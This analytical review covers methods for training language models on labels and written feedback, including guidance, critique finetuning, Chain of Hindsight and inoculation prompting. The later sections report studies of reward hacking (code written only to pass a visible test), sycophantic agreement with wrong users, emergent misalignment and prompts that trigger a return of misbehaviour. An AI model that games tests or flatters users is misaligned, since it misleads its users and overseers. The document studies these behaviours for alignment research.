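|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 38% |
| Conditioned on "good" | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Two rounds, or guidance of strength one | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 76% |
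| Three rounds, or guidance of strength two | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 82% |
| Guidance of strength one, token by token | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 80% |

The difference comes from the first word. As before, A and B begin with "Because" and C begins with "Water". The formula for whole responses weights "Because" by the average of $g^2$ over the responses that begin with it, which is 0.10. The formula for single tokens averages $g$ first, which gives 25%, and then squares it to get 0.0625. When the responses differ in quality, the square of the average is always smaller than the average of the squares. Token-by-token guidance therefore gives less weight to openings with mixed results, even though it could steer towards the better continuation later.

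In this example, that mistake raises the share of good responses from 76% to 80%, because the opening it avoids is the worse one. In other cases, it can lower the share. Suppose two openings are equally common. Half the responses that follow the first have a 90% chance of a good rating and half have a 10% chance, while every response that follows the second has a 60% chance. Guidance over whole responses would produce the first opening more often, and 75% of responses would be rated good. Token-by-token guidance would produce the second more often, and 72% would be rated good.

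Extra rounds and guidance cannot produce a response that has zero probability under the base distribution. With more rounds, the model in the example gets closer to always writing C, and anything better than C has to come from the network generalising during training. Progress is also slow where all responses have similar chances of a good rating, which *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes as the method's typical failure. Rounds and guidance amplify the raters' mistakes too.

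Each round requires new responses and ratings, while guidance requires a second prediction for every token. Guidance also needs a model that behaves sensibly without a label. A developer can get one by leaving the label off some training examples, as Sennrich and colleagues did with politeness. Guidance divides one estimated probability by another, so errors in the estimates for rare tokens can matter a lot. If the unlabelled estimate for a token is four times too low, guidance of strength one makes that token four times too likely before rescaling.

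Guidance can be used to request a higher return than any in the training data. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) trained a model to control a four-legged robot, using data with returns between 0.07 and 0.68, then used guidance to request a return of 1. The robot earned more reward than it did without a requested return. But far more runs ended early than with a model whose training returns reached 1, which the paper attributes to larger guidance steps towards the distant target.

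### Describing a better evaluator

A label can also describe the person or program that gives the feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained models on feedback from flawed evaluators, with a description of each evaluator in the prompt. They then prompted the models with a description of an ideal evaluator that had never appeared in training. They hope the model learns to satisfy whichever evaluator the label describes.

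Their first experiment was about political bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered political prompts for four imagined editors, two progressive and two conservative, arguing more strongly when the request suited the editor's politics. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on these answers, each labelled with a description of its editor, and then asked the model to write for an "unbiased" editor. For comparison, they trained one model without labels and another with the labels shuffled, so that the description usually didn't match the answer.

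Another Claude model judged whether answers to paired prompts from opposite political sides were equally good. It found the labelled model even-handed on 64.8% of pairs, the unlabelled model on 49.8% and the shuffled model on 49.4%. The shuffled model also had extra words in its prompts but showed no gain, so the improvement depended on the labels matching the answers.

But the original Llama model, given the same request for an unbiased answer and no finetuning, was even-handed on 82.0% of pairs. Training on biased answers without labels lowered that figure by 32 points, and accurate labels prevented a little under half of the loss. The original model could already give unbiased answers on request, so the labels may mainly have tied the bias to the four editors, much as inoculation prompting ties unwanted behaviour to an instruction. This would be useful to a developer with only biased data,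 but it isn't evidence that a model can surpass what it could do before. The original model refused more often, 8.7% of the time compared with 0.5% for the model trained with labels.

The second experiment tested whether a model would correct a user's arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition and a user's answer, which was wrong half the time, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. Before training, the model was right 52.6% of the time, because it agreed with nearly every answer. Harris and colleagues then trained it with PPO on prompts that gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage. If the user was wrong, saying so earned a reward of 1, while agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the suggestibility. Suggestibility ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was set to 0% in the test.

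| Training | Accuracy | Wrong agreement, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| No labels | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| Shuffled labels | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Correct labels | 73.8% | 21.6% |

The average for correct labels combines two different outcomes. In six of nine runs, the model learned to follow the label, while in the other three it kept agreeing with users. If those three stayed near their starting accuracy, the six successful runs averaged about 84%.

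The test was also easier than it sounds, even though the ideal evaluator was left out of training. By the paper's reward formula, correcting a wrong answer earned more than agreeing with it whenever the label was below about 67%, as half the training labels were. So training had already rewarded honesty more under fairly strict evaluators, and the model only had to do at 0% what had earned more reward at 40%. For the model trained without labels, agreeing and correcting earned the same on average, so the reward did not push it to change. The experiment shows that labels can separate honest feedback from flattering feedback, but not that a model can learn honesty when every evaluator in training rewards flattery.

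Harris and colleagues also chose when to stop training by testing the model at 17%, a label they had kept out of the training data. They could do this because answers to arithmetic problems can be checked. A developer who needs this method because nobody can judge the answers well couldn't run that test. Harris and colleagues raise another possible problem, that a model may learn what real evaluators reward and disregard the description of an evaluator that doesn't exist. They expect models to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

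## Feedback written in words

A grade records how good an answer is, while a written comment can also explain what is wrong with it. Meaningful phrases have worked better as labels than arbitrary tokens. There is less evidence that a model learns more from detailed criticism than from a grade. In one test on summaries, training on free-form comments brought no improvement.

### Four places for a comment

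In the ice example, the tenth answer explained correctly that water expands as it freezes, but added that all liquids do. Suppose a rater comments, "Right about water, but most liquids shrink when they freeze." A developer can use this comment in training in four ways:

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | The question | A corrected answer, without the false claim |
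| Feedback first | The comment, then the question | The original answer, false claim included |
| Critique finetuning | The question, then the original answer | The comment |
| Chain of Hindsight | The question, "a bad answer is", the original answer, "a good answer is" | A better answer |

In refinement, a language model uses the comment to correct the answer. The developer then discards the comment and the original answer and finetunes on the correction. This is ordinary SFT with better examples, and it produces a usable example from an answer that a filter would have deleted.

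Feedback-first training is conditional training in which the label is a written comment. The model learns which answers get which comments, so the user can later ask for a good answer by supplying a comment that only a good answer would get. Luo and colleagues call a model trained this way a feedback-conditional policy.

Critique finetuning puts the feedback after the answer instead of before it, so the model learns to judge answers. Chain of Hindsight puts a worse and a better answer in the same text so the model can learn how they differ. In this layout, the comment is usually just a stock phrase.

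Critique finetuning and feedback-first training split up the same probability in different ways. With $y$ for the answer and $f$ for the comment,

$$p(y \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y) = p(f \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, f)$$

In critique finetuning, the model learns $p(f \mid x, y)$, the probability of a comment given a prompt and an answer, while in feedback-first training it learns $p(y \mid x, f)$, the probability of an answer given a prompt and a comment.

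### How much a comment can reveal

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, note that no theory yet explains when written feedback improves learning. The entropy argument for control tokens at least sets a limit for feedback-first training. A program always gives the same answer the same label, but a critic may comment on it in several ways. The most that the comment can reduce the loss is then

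$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, F) = H(F \mid X) - H(F \mid X, Y)$$

The last term measures how unpredictable the comment remains for someone who has read the answer.

Suppose a critic uses eight comments equally often, and the answer always determines which comment it gets. The comment can then reduce the loss by up to 2.08 nats per answer, compared with 0.69 for a reliable good-or-bad label that splits the answers evenly. If the critic words each comment in one of ten ways at random, the comment's entropy and its entropy given the answer rise by the same amount, so the limit stays at 2.08. But if the critic ignores the answer half the time and picks a comment at random, the limit falls to 0.54. A detailed but unreliable comment can therefore reduce the loss less than a reliable good-or-bad label.

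### Using the comment to write a better answer

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tests refinement on summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT summarised 100 posts, the researchers wrote a comment on each summary, and InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each. For each summary, the researchers kept the revision whose embedding was most similar to that of the comment, since their comments often described what a better summary would contain. They then finetuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

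Judges preferred this model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 finetuned on InstructGPT's first drafts. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with paid annotators and up to 5,000 posts. Each annotator described the most important fault in a summary and wrote an ideal summary. This time, choosing revisions by similarity to the annotator's comment worked no better than choosing at random, so the researchers had a language model judge which of five revisions best addressed the comment.

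With 5,000 examples, the model finetuned on revisions beat the annotators' summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for finetuning on the annotators' summaries and 27.3% for finetuning on first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the leads are again modest. The scores aren't comparable with the earlier 51% because the annotators' summaries were much better than the Reddit users'. With 100 examples, revisions did no better than first drafts, and the finetuned model did worse than the instruction-trained model that had written those drafts. The success of 2022 therefore didn't recur. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the annotators' more varied comments were harder to use than the researchers' own had been.

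Surprisingly, training GPT-3 to copy the revisions worked better than training it to copy the annotators' summaries, which judges rated higher. The revisions were easier for GPT-3 to predict, so it could probably imitate them more closely. An example's value for training thus depends on both its quality and how well the model can copy it.

The model made much of the improvement without needing a comment. Judges preferred its revision to the first draft 59.4% of the time when it was asked only to improve the draft, and 63.9% of the time when it was also given a comment. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the latter figure to 69.1%. The comment had a clear effect on content. Revisions written with it fixed the fault it described 49.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without it.

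Ordinary comparisons were at least as useful as comments. The researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-trained model. This method beat every finetuned model but took far more computation per summary. Picking the best of 64 from the model finetuned on revisions raised that model's score to 50.8%, level with the annotators.

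### Reaching answers that the model wouldn't write

Refinement has a different target from filtering and conditioning. Before any selection among revisions, the target is

$$q(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y,\, f} p(y \mid x)\; p(f \mid x, y)\; p_{\text{refine}}(y' \mid x, y, f)$$

where $y'$ is the revision and $p_{\text{refine}}$ the model that writes it. Filtering and conditioning never produce a response with a base probability of zero. Refinement can, if a comment on another response leads the revising model to it.

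Scheurer and colleagues derive their method from a different target distribution, in which better revisions are more probable. To reach that target from samples of $q$, they would have to weight revisions more heavily when $q$ seldom produces them. They can't calculate $q$, so they treat it as constant and keep only the top-rated revision. Because of these simplifications, the derivation explains the method's design without guaranteeing its result.

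The method also needs a model that can follow the comment. In a test that required deleting up to three named offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 returned exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, while a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time. These models date from 2020, so the size needed today is probably smaller.

### Phrases in place of tokens

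*Quark* labelled each group of scores with a new token that had no meaning to the model before training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* introduced a method called ALT, which replaced the tokens with phrases but kept the repeated rounds of writing, scoring and training.

The fairest test of ALT was on Reddit summaries, where it and a version of Quark used the same starting model and reward model. Both methods divided the scores into five groups, which Quark labelled with tokens and ALT with phrases from "Excellent" to "Horrible". GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with those of a model trained with PPO, and preferred Quark's 36% of the time and ALT's 50%. ALT also learned in fewer steps. The phrases carry the same information as the tokens, so ALT's advantage presumably comes from what the model had already learned about the words.

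ALT matched PPO with fewer training samples only if each post counts as one sample. By that count, ALT used 19,000 and PPO used 116,000. But ALT generated 96 summaries per post, for about 2,000 posts in each of ten rounds, and trained on about a tenth of the nearly two million summaries.

The toxicity results are harder to interpret because Perspective API changes over time. Quark's average worst score over 25 attempts was 0.196 in its own paper, but 0.148 when the ALT researchers tested the same model with a newer version of the API. ALT scored 0.082, but it had trained against the newer version. The ALT paper's claim of 62% less toxicity than PPO compares ALT's score from the newer version with a PPO score from an older one.

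These phrases are all still grades, but in another run on summaries, GPT-3.5 wrote free-form comments. After six rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 51% of the time, which is no improvement. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, and the researchers suspect this ruined the training signal. The entropy limit supports that explanation, since contradictory comments reveal little about the text that follows.

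GPT-3.5 was more consistent when it had to choose among four fixed phrases about a chatbot's helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on these phrases increased the number of replies that GPT-3.5 classed as "Harmless and very helpful" by 49% and halved the number it classed as "Harmful".

### Comments on mathematics

Luo and colleagues had more success with feedback in sentences, using a newer critic that could check each solution against the right answer. They had Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, write eight solutions to each mathematics problem. They discarded problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, and kept one right and one wrong solution for each remaining problem. The critic, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, then wrote a comment on every solution. It could call the reasoning incomplete, for instance, but was instructed not to point out where the solution went wrong.

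The researchers then trained the base model for one pass on all these solutions, right and wrong, with each comment placed before its problem. When they used the trained model, they put a favourable comment before the problem, such as "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion."

They then continued training in rounds. In each round, the model was prompted with a favourable comment and wrote four solutions to each of 2,048 problems, and GPT-5-nano commented on the results. The model trained on every solution with the comment it received, so a failed attempt at a good solution became an example of a bad one. If every solution had received the requested comment, the first update would have changed nothing on average, because a model already fits samples of its own output. The model therefore learns from the differences between the requested comments and the ones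 GPT-5-nano gave.

For comparison, they used filtered SFT on the right solutions and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question and compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of answers with a negative one. The scores here also came from GPT-5-nano, which scored each solution from 0 to 10 when it wrote its comment.

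| Training | Mathematics, five tests | General reasoning, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Filtered SFT | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Comments, fixed data | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Filtered SFT, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, fixed data, then rounds | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On fixed data, filtering beat comments on both sets of tests. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise in the unfiltered data.

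With these rounds, training on comments worked about as well as GRPO. The 0.3-point lead in mathematics is too small to matter, because two of the five tests have only 30 questions each, and one more right answer on either would raise the average by 0.67 points. The training settings had a larger effect. With 512 problems per round instead of 2,048, the model trained on comments scored 35.3. With this smaller set, comments in the style of an ordinary user ("I am confused") lowered the score to 32.8, still well above the untrained model.

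GPT-5-nano gave GRPO higher scores by the end of training, although the two methods solved about as many problems. Luo and colleagues take this to suggest that training on comments is less likely to exploit a judge's weaknesses. That is plausible, since GRPO trains directly for a high score, but the experiment doesn't show how GRPO got the higher scores.

They present their method as needing no verifier, numerical scores or filtering. In this experiment, though, they chose the training solutions by checking the answers and used GPT-5-nano's scores to pick out the favourable comments. GPT-5-nano also saw the right final answer before commenting. The model could learn from written comments, but those comments included the same judgement of right or wrong that a filter would have used.

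### Whether mixed criticism adds up to praise

The best argument for comments over grades is that a model might combine comments it has seen separately. For example, one solution might get the comment "correct but long-winded" and another "concise but wrong". Luo and colleagues hope that a model trained on both could respond to "correct and concise" with a solution better than either. They compare this to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers.

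Their experiments don't test this. The favourable comments came from a pool of comments that GPT-5-nano had already written about real solutions, so the training data contained examples of what the researchers later requested. A proper test would remove every purely favourable comment and its solution from the training data, then request one, so that the outcome would depend on how the network generalises.

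For the combination to work, the network has to learn "correct" and "concise" as separate properties. Results for single comments on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, give some reason to doubt that it does:

| Comment in the prompt, paraphrased | Problems solved | Solutions with code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct and readable, but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
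| Correct and clear, but with needless code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

The model clearly used the comments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the model that was not trained on the comments, solved 76% to 78% of the problems whichever comment it was given.

But the second and third comments both call the solution correct, and both led to accuracy below the base model's 63.8% without a comment. A model that had learned "correct" as a separate property should have stayed accurate while becoming wordier or adding code. This one seems to have learned partly that any criticism goes with worse solutions. With only one comment of each type, other explanations are possible, such as the model making mistakes because it writes code it can't run.

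Some properties also conflict. When the favourable comments included praise for concision, the model's solutions became shorter over the rounds and its training loss became unstable. Luo and colleagues think this was a feedback loop in which short solutions earned praise for being short and further training made them shorter still. Without comments about length, solutions grew longer, and the researchers suggest that reliable mathematics benefits from long reasoning.

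### Learning to write the comment

Critique finetuning did far worse than any other method in Luo and colleagues' comparison. It lowered the base model's average mathematics score from 27.0 to 9.1. Training on the same solutions and comments, but with the comments placed before the solutions, raised the score to 28.8.

The model's training makes this result less surprising. The loss covers only the comment, so the model never trained on writing a solution, and the comments were a few general adjectives. It may have learned to produce a short verdict where the test required several steps of reasoning. Luo and colleagues say the method can work well with detailed critiques, as its inventors had found. Explaining why a particular step is wrong requires working through it, so writing a detailed critique is closer to solving the problem.

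A developer could also leave the answering model unchanged and use the trained critic only to filter its answers. The developer would keep each answer with the probability that the critic assigns to a particular favourable comment on it. If the critic's estimates are right, the kept answers would have the same distribution as answers conditioned on that comment. However, the probability of any exact comment is tiny, so this filter would reject almost every answer. A practical version would need to use the combined probability of all favourable comments.

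### A bad answer and a good one in the same text

Liu and colleagues trained Chain of Hindsight on pairs of answers, one of which a rater had preferred. The pairs came from public datasets of answers to questions, conversations with an assistant, and summaries. A program inserted each pair into a template such as "A bad answer is {negative}, a good answer is {positive}". There were about two dozen templates, which differed in wording and order. Three of them, as printed in the paper, put the preferred answer after the unfavourable label, probably by mistake.

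The model trains on the whole chain, but a mask excludes the template's words from the loss, just as Rathi and Radford's loss masking excluded medical words. When the model predicts the second answer, it can use the first answer and both labels, whereas conditional SFT gives it only one label.

In another passage, the paper describes averaging the loss over only the last answer in the chain. The difference matters because Liu and colleagues later prompt the model with "Good" and no bad answer, which resembles the start of a chain whose good answer comes first. A loss over only the last answer would not train the model on that case.

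The two answers in a pair are often similar, so the model could reduce its loss by copying the first into the second. To discourage this, the researchers hid a random 0% to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. The paper doesn't report how the model performs without this step, so we can't tell whether hiding so few tokens is enough.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and OPT, a family of open models from Meta. Training for every method also included some ordinary pretraining text to preserve general abilities. Then 75 raters compared Chain of Hindsight with each alternative. The table leaves out ties.

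| Alternative | Summaries: chain preferred | Summaries: alternative preferred | Dialogue: chain preferred | Dialogue: alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| Conditional SFT | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| SFT with unlikelihood | 61.7% | 21.4% | 56.0% | 13.9% |
| RLHF | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Raters never compared conditional SFT directly with SFT. Chain of Hindsight's lead over conditional SFT was slightly smaller than its lead over SFT on both tasks, which indirectly suggests that conditional SFT was a little better. Conditional SFT also did better on two automatic measures, ROUGE for summaries and accuracy at identifying which of two conversations people had preferred. The second measure is weak evidence of how well a model writes, and it favours a model that has seen bad answers with labels.

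The experiment also provides little evidence about written criticism. The templates only restate which answer the rater preferred, so their varied wording adds no information to a two-way label. In a direct comparison on summaries, raters preferred the version with the full set of templates 15.1% of the time and the version with plain "good" and "bad" 10.6% of the time, with 74.3% ties. (The paper's text gives 14.1% and 11.6%.) Even without the extra wording, the chain beat RLHF by 42.4% to 32.1%. Most of its advantage therefore came from something other than the wording, perhaps from training on two answers side by side.

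Training on chains did teach the model to revise. When Liu and colleagues asked for an improved summary and then a further improvement, their model's scores rose each time, while the RLHF model's did not. This is a natural result of training on bad answers followed by better ones, which neither filtered nor conditional SFT does.

The method doesn't succeed on every task or model. Liu and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than the SFT methods on their smallest models. In the *NAT* experiments on school mathematics, it scored below both filtering and labels on single solutions.

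### Training a model to do without the comment

A feedback-first model needs a comment in its prompt each time someone uses it. To remove this need, a developer can train the model without the comment to match its own behaviour with the comment. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's output. For each prompt, it minimises

$$\text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x, f) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

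where $p_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that sees the comment $f$. The simplest way is to have the frozen copy write answers and finetune on them. Matching its full probabilities for each next token provides more information per answer, because a sampled text shows only one of the words that could have come next.

The comment has to be a favourable one. If the developer used all the comments in the proportions in which they occur, the trained model would learn their average:

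$$\sum_f p(f \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, f) = p(y \mid x)$$

This is the base distribution again. In the three-response example, C has probability 0.47 after "good" and 0.03 after "bad", so its overall probability is $0.38 \times 0.47 + 0.62 \times 0.03 \approx 0.20$, the same as it was originally. Refinement doesn't have this problem, because its comments describe an earlier answer and the model learns to write the corrected one. Unfavourable comments are then the most useful, since they show what to change.

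If the old model has learned the posterior perfectly, distilling the responses it gives when conditioned on "good" produces the same model as filtered SFT. Training on labels first can help only where the old model, conditioned on "good", does better than a model trained on the good examples alone. This might happen on hard problems for which the data contain no right answer, but the old model's attempts may be wrong, so the developer would want to check them before training on them.

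Wrong comments are a risk for every method that has a model act on criticism. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with critiques in its context may learn to follow them even when they are mistaken. A user who supplies a mistaken critique can remove it from the prompt, but if a developer finetunes the model on answers that followed one, the mistake is in the weights and the prompt no longer shows where it came from.

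## What a labelled model does when no label is given

A model trained on labelled feedback learns to write good or bad responses when given the matching label, but without a label it can behave as it did before training, however much data it trained on. Finetuning on filtered examples, by contrast, changes what the model does by default.

### Back to the old mixture

In the three-response example, raters approve of 64% of the conditional model's responses after "good", as they do for the filtered model, but only 22% after "bad". Suppose the loss also covers the labels, as it did for Korbak and colleagues. Given only a prompt, the model starts by writing a label itself, "good" 38% of the time and "bad" 62% of the time, as in its training data. Its overall share of good responses is then

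$$0.38 \times 0.64 + 0.62 \times 0.22 \approx 0.38$$

which is the base model's share. Someone who doesn't know about the labels gets no benefit from the ratings.

### Repairing the default

The simplest remedy is to supply the label every time, as OpenChat's developers do. A chatbot can add it to each prompt without showing it to the user. But anyone who runs the weights directly can leave the label out or replace it with "bad".

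Another remedy is to leave the label off some training examples, as Sennrich and colleagues did. This improves the default only if good examples lose their labels more often than bad ones. If $d_{\text{good}}$ and $d_{\text{bad}}$ are the chances that a good or bad example loses its label, and $g(y)$ is the chance of a good rating, the model should learn

$$p(y \mid x, \text{no label}) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\bigl[d_{\text{good}}\, g(y) + d_{\text{bad}}\,(1 - g(y))\bigr]$$

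When good and bad examples are equally likely to lose their labels, removing labels favours no response over another, so the model's distribution without a label is the base distribution. When only good examples lose their labels, that distribution is instead the posterior that filtered SFT aims at.

| Examples that lose their label | Good responses without a label |
|---|---|
| The same share of good and bad | 38% |
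| Half of the good, a tenth of the bad | 53% |
| All of the good, a tenth of the bad | 58% |
| Only good ones | 64% |

A developer can also finish training on unlabelled text. MeCo, a 2025 method for pretraining on text labelled with metadata, does this. For quality labels, the result depends on which text comes last. Finishing on the full mixture gives a default of 38%, while finishing on the good responses alone gives 64%. The second option is filtered SFT on a model that has already learned from the bad responses, so it might combine the advantages of both methods. However, the labels may have less effect after a long stretch of training without them.

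### Labelling only the unwanted examples

The last row of the table suggests a simpler design, which is to label every bad example and no good ones. Caswell and colleagues labelled machine-made translations this way, and Maini and colleagues labelled harmful passages. In finetuning, a version that puts the label in ordinary words is called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) both published it in October 2025, in separate papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

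The developer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, puts it in front of the training examples that show this behaviour, and finetunes with the usual loss. When people use the model, the instruction is no longer there. "Inoculation" refers to this brief exposure during training.

Tan and colleagues' clearest test used school mathematics questions, with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary finetuning on this mixture, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40% of the time. They then finetuned a new model on the same mixture, with "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish examples only. When tested without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish. Finetuning on the French half alone should have had the same effect, so this experiment agrees with the theory but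 shows no advantage over filtering.

Inoculation can also be used when every example has the fault and a filter would delete the whole dataset. Tan and colleagues finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,000 answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn only one of these habits. In the test, they prompted the model to be a helpful assistant and to be concise.

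| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

Neither kind of answer in the table occurred in the training data. The mixture argument can't predict this result, because it applies only to the kinds of prompts that appeared in training. Removing the request to be concise from the test prompt lowered the second row's share of answers in English capitals from 75% to 35%.

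Wichers and colleagues tried the same thing with cheating in programming. They finetuned the base model Qwen 2 7B on solutions that all returned the value expected by one visible test instead of solving the problem. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. The inoculation instruction asked for code that would work only on the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after finetuning than before, although none of the finetuning examples solved the problem they were given. They suggest that the model still learned proper syntax and how to follow instructions.

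Another use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when finetuning on three datasets that cause this. The instruction greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour, but the models still learned the narrow habit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

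### Why an instruction can take the blame

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. If "You always speak in Spanish" already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish words add little to the loss. Training then does little to make the model speak Spanish everywhere, and mainly changes behaviour the instruction doesn't account for.

Wichers and colleagues put this into a rough formula. Let $T^*$ be how strongly the training data show a trait, and $T_s$ how strongly the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. After training, the trait's level without the instruction has changed by

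$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ measures how well the change carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for flattery, while the untrained model scores 10 normally and 70 when told to flatter. Ordinary training would raise the normal score to 80. With the instruction in place, training has to add only 10 points, and if $k = 1$, the model ends up at 20 without it.

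The formula also predicts that if an instruction brings out the wanted trait along with the unwanted one, the model will learn neither. Wichers and colleagues found this when they inoculated against playfulness in answers that were both playful and empathetic. Asking for playfulness also made the answers more empathetic, and the trained model did not learn empathy. In these small tests, $k$ was close to 1.

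If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training should inoculate better against it. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet inoculation still worked, so something besides this mechanism must have contributed.

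Tan and colleagues found more direct support by teaching a model a new association. They first trained it to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Then they trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice". The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, or replaced Alice with a generic helpful assistant in the second, the model started answering in German as Bob. The name "Alice" therefore kept the German training from changing Bob's answers only when the model had already learned to expect German from Alice. This effect was weaker in a similar test with capital letters.

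Finding a suitable instruction can be difficult. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. A model with strong safety training may also refuse to act out the fault. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why its instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour. An instruction to play a wicked adviser, the best of ten rewordings, was more successful.

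Inoculation also can't teach the model the behaviour the developer wants instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested it on arithmetic, where a good answer has to reject the user's false claim and give the right result. On a benchmark designed to rule out shortcuts, inoculated models rarely corrected the user. In the Spanish and French mixture, the unlabelled French answers showed the model what to do without the instruction. When every answer in the data flatters the user, the model has no such examples to learn from.

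### How much comes from changing the prompt

An inoculated model trains with one prompt and answers with another. Finetuned habits tend to be strongest under the prompt used in training, so any change of prompt could weaken them, whatever the instruction says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that this explains part of the published results. (Warncke is also one of Tan's co-authors.)

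One study repeated seven earlier experiments and added prompts unrelated to the unwanted habit, such as a fact about Venus. In some experiments, these irrelevant prompts also suppressed the habit. One significantly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Training the model with its standard system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and testing it with a different harmless one also significantly reduced this misalignment.

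The change of prompt can also suppress what the developer wanted to keep. In one experiment, the model was supposed to learn to answer in French but not to become playful. With a single fixed instruction asking for playfulness, it learned neither habit well. When Riché and Warncke reworded the instruction thousands of times, so that no fixed phrase marked the training data, the model recovered most of the French and became only slightly more playful. But in the insecure code experiment, rewording removed all the protection. They conclude that the prompt change accounts for part of the effect, but they couldn't determine how much, and the amount varies between experiments. They ran each condition only once.

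Other results show that the content of the instruction matters. In Tan and colleagues' insecure code experiment, a harmless instruction with very similar wording gave no protection. The instructions in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also gave more protection than placebo prompts. Some of that protection remained when the instruction was present during the test, so a change of prompt between training and the test can't explain the part that remained.

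This objection matters most when every training example has the instruction. If only the bad examples have it, the good ones are already in the form users will see, and a change of prompt can't weaken what the model learned from them. The bad behaviour then stays with its label, which is the intended result and what the mixture argument predicts.

### When the behaviour comes back

A label separates good behaviour from bad only if the model responds to the label and little else. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that harmless prompts can also bring back the unwanted behaviour. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model then gave misaligned answers when its system prompt said "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one finetuned on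 secure code.

In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers that match details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner, with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions also share an unusual formatting request. After ordinary finetuning, models given this request called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without it, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was nearly 100%, so the instruction produced the behaviour more reliably than ordinary finetuning had.

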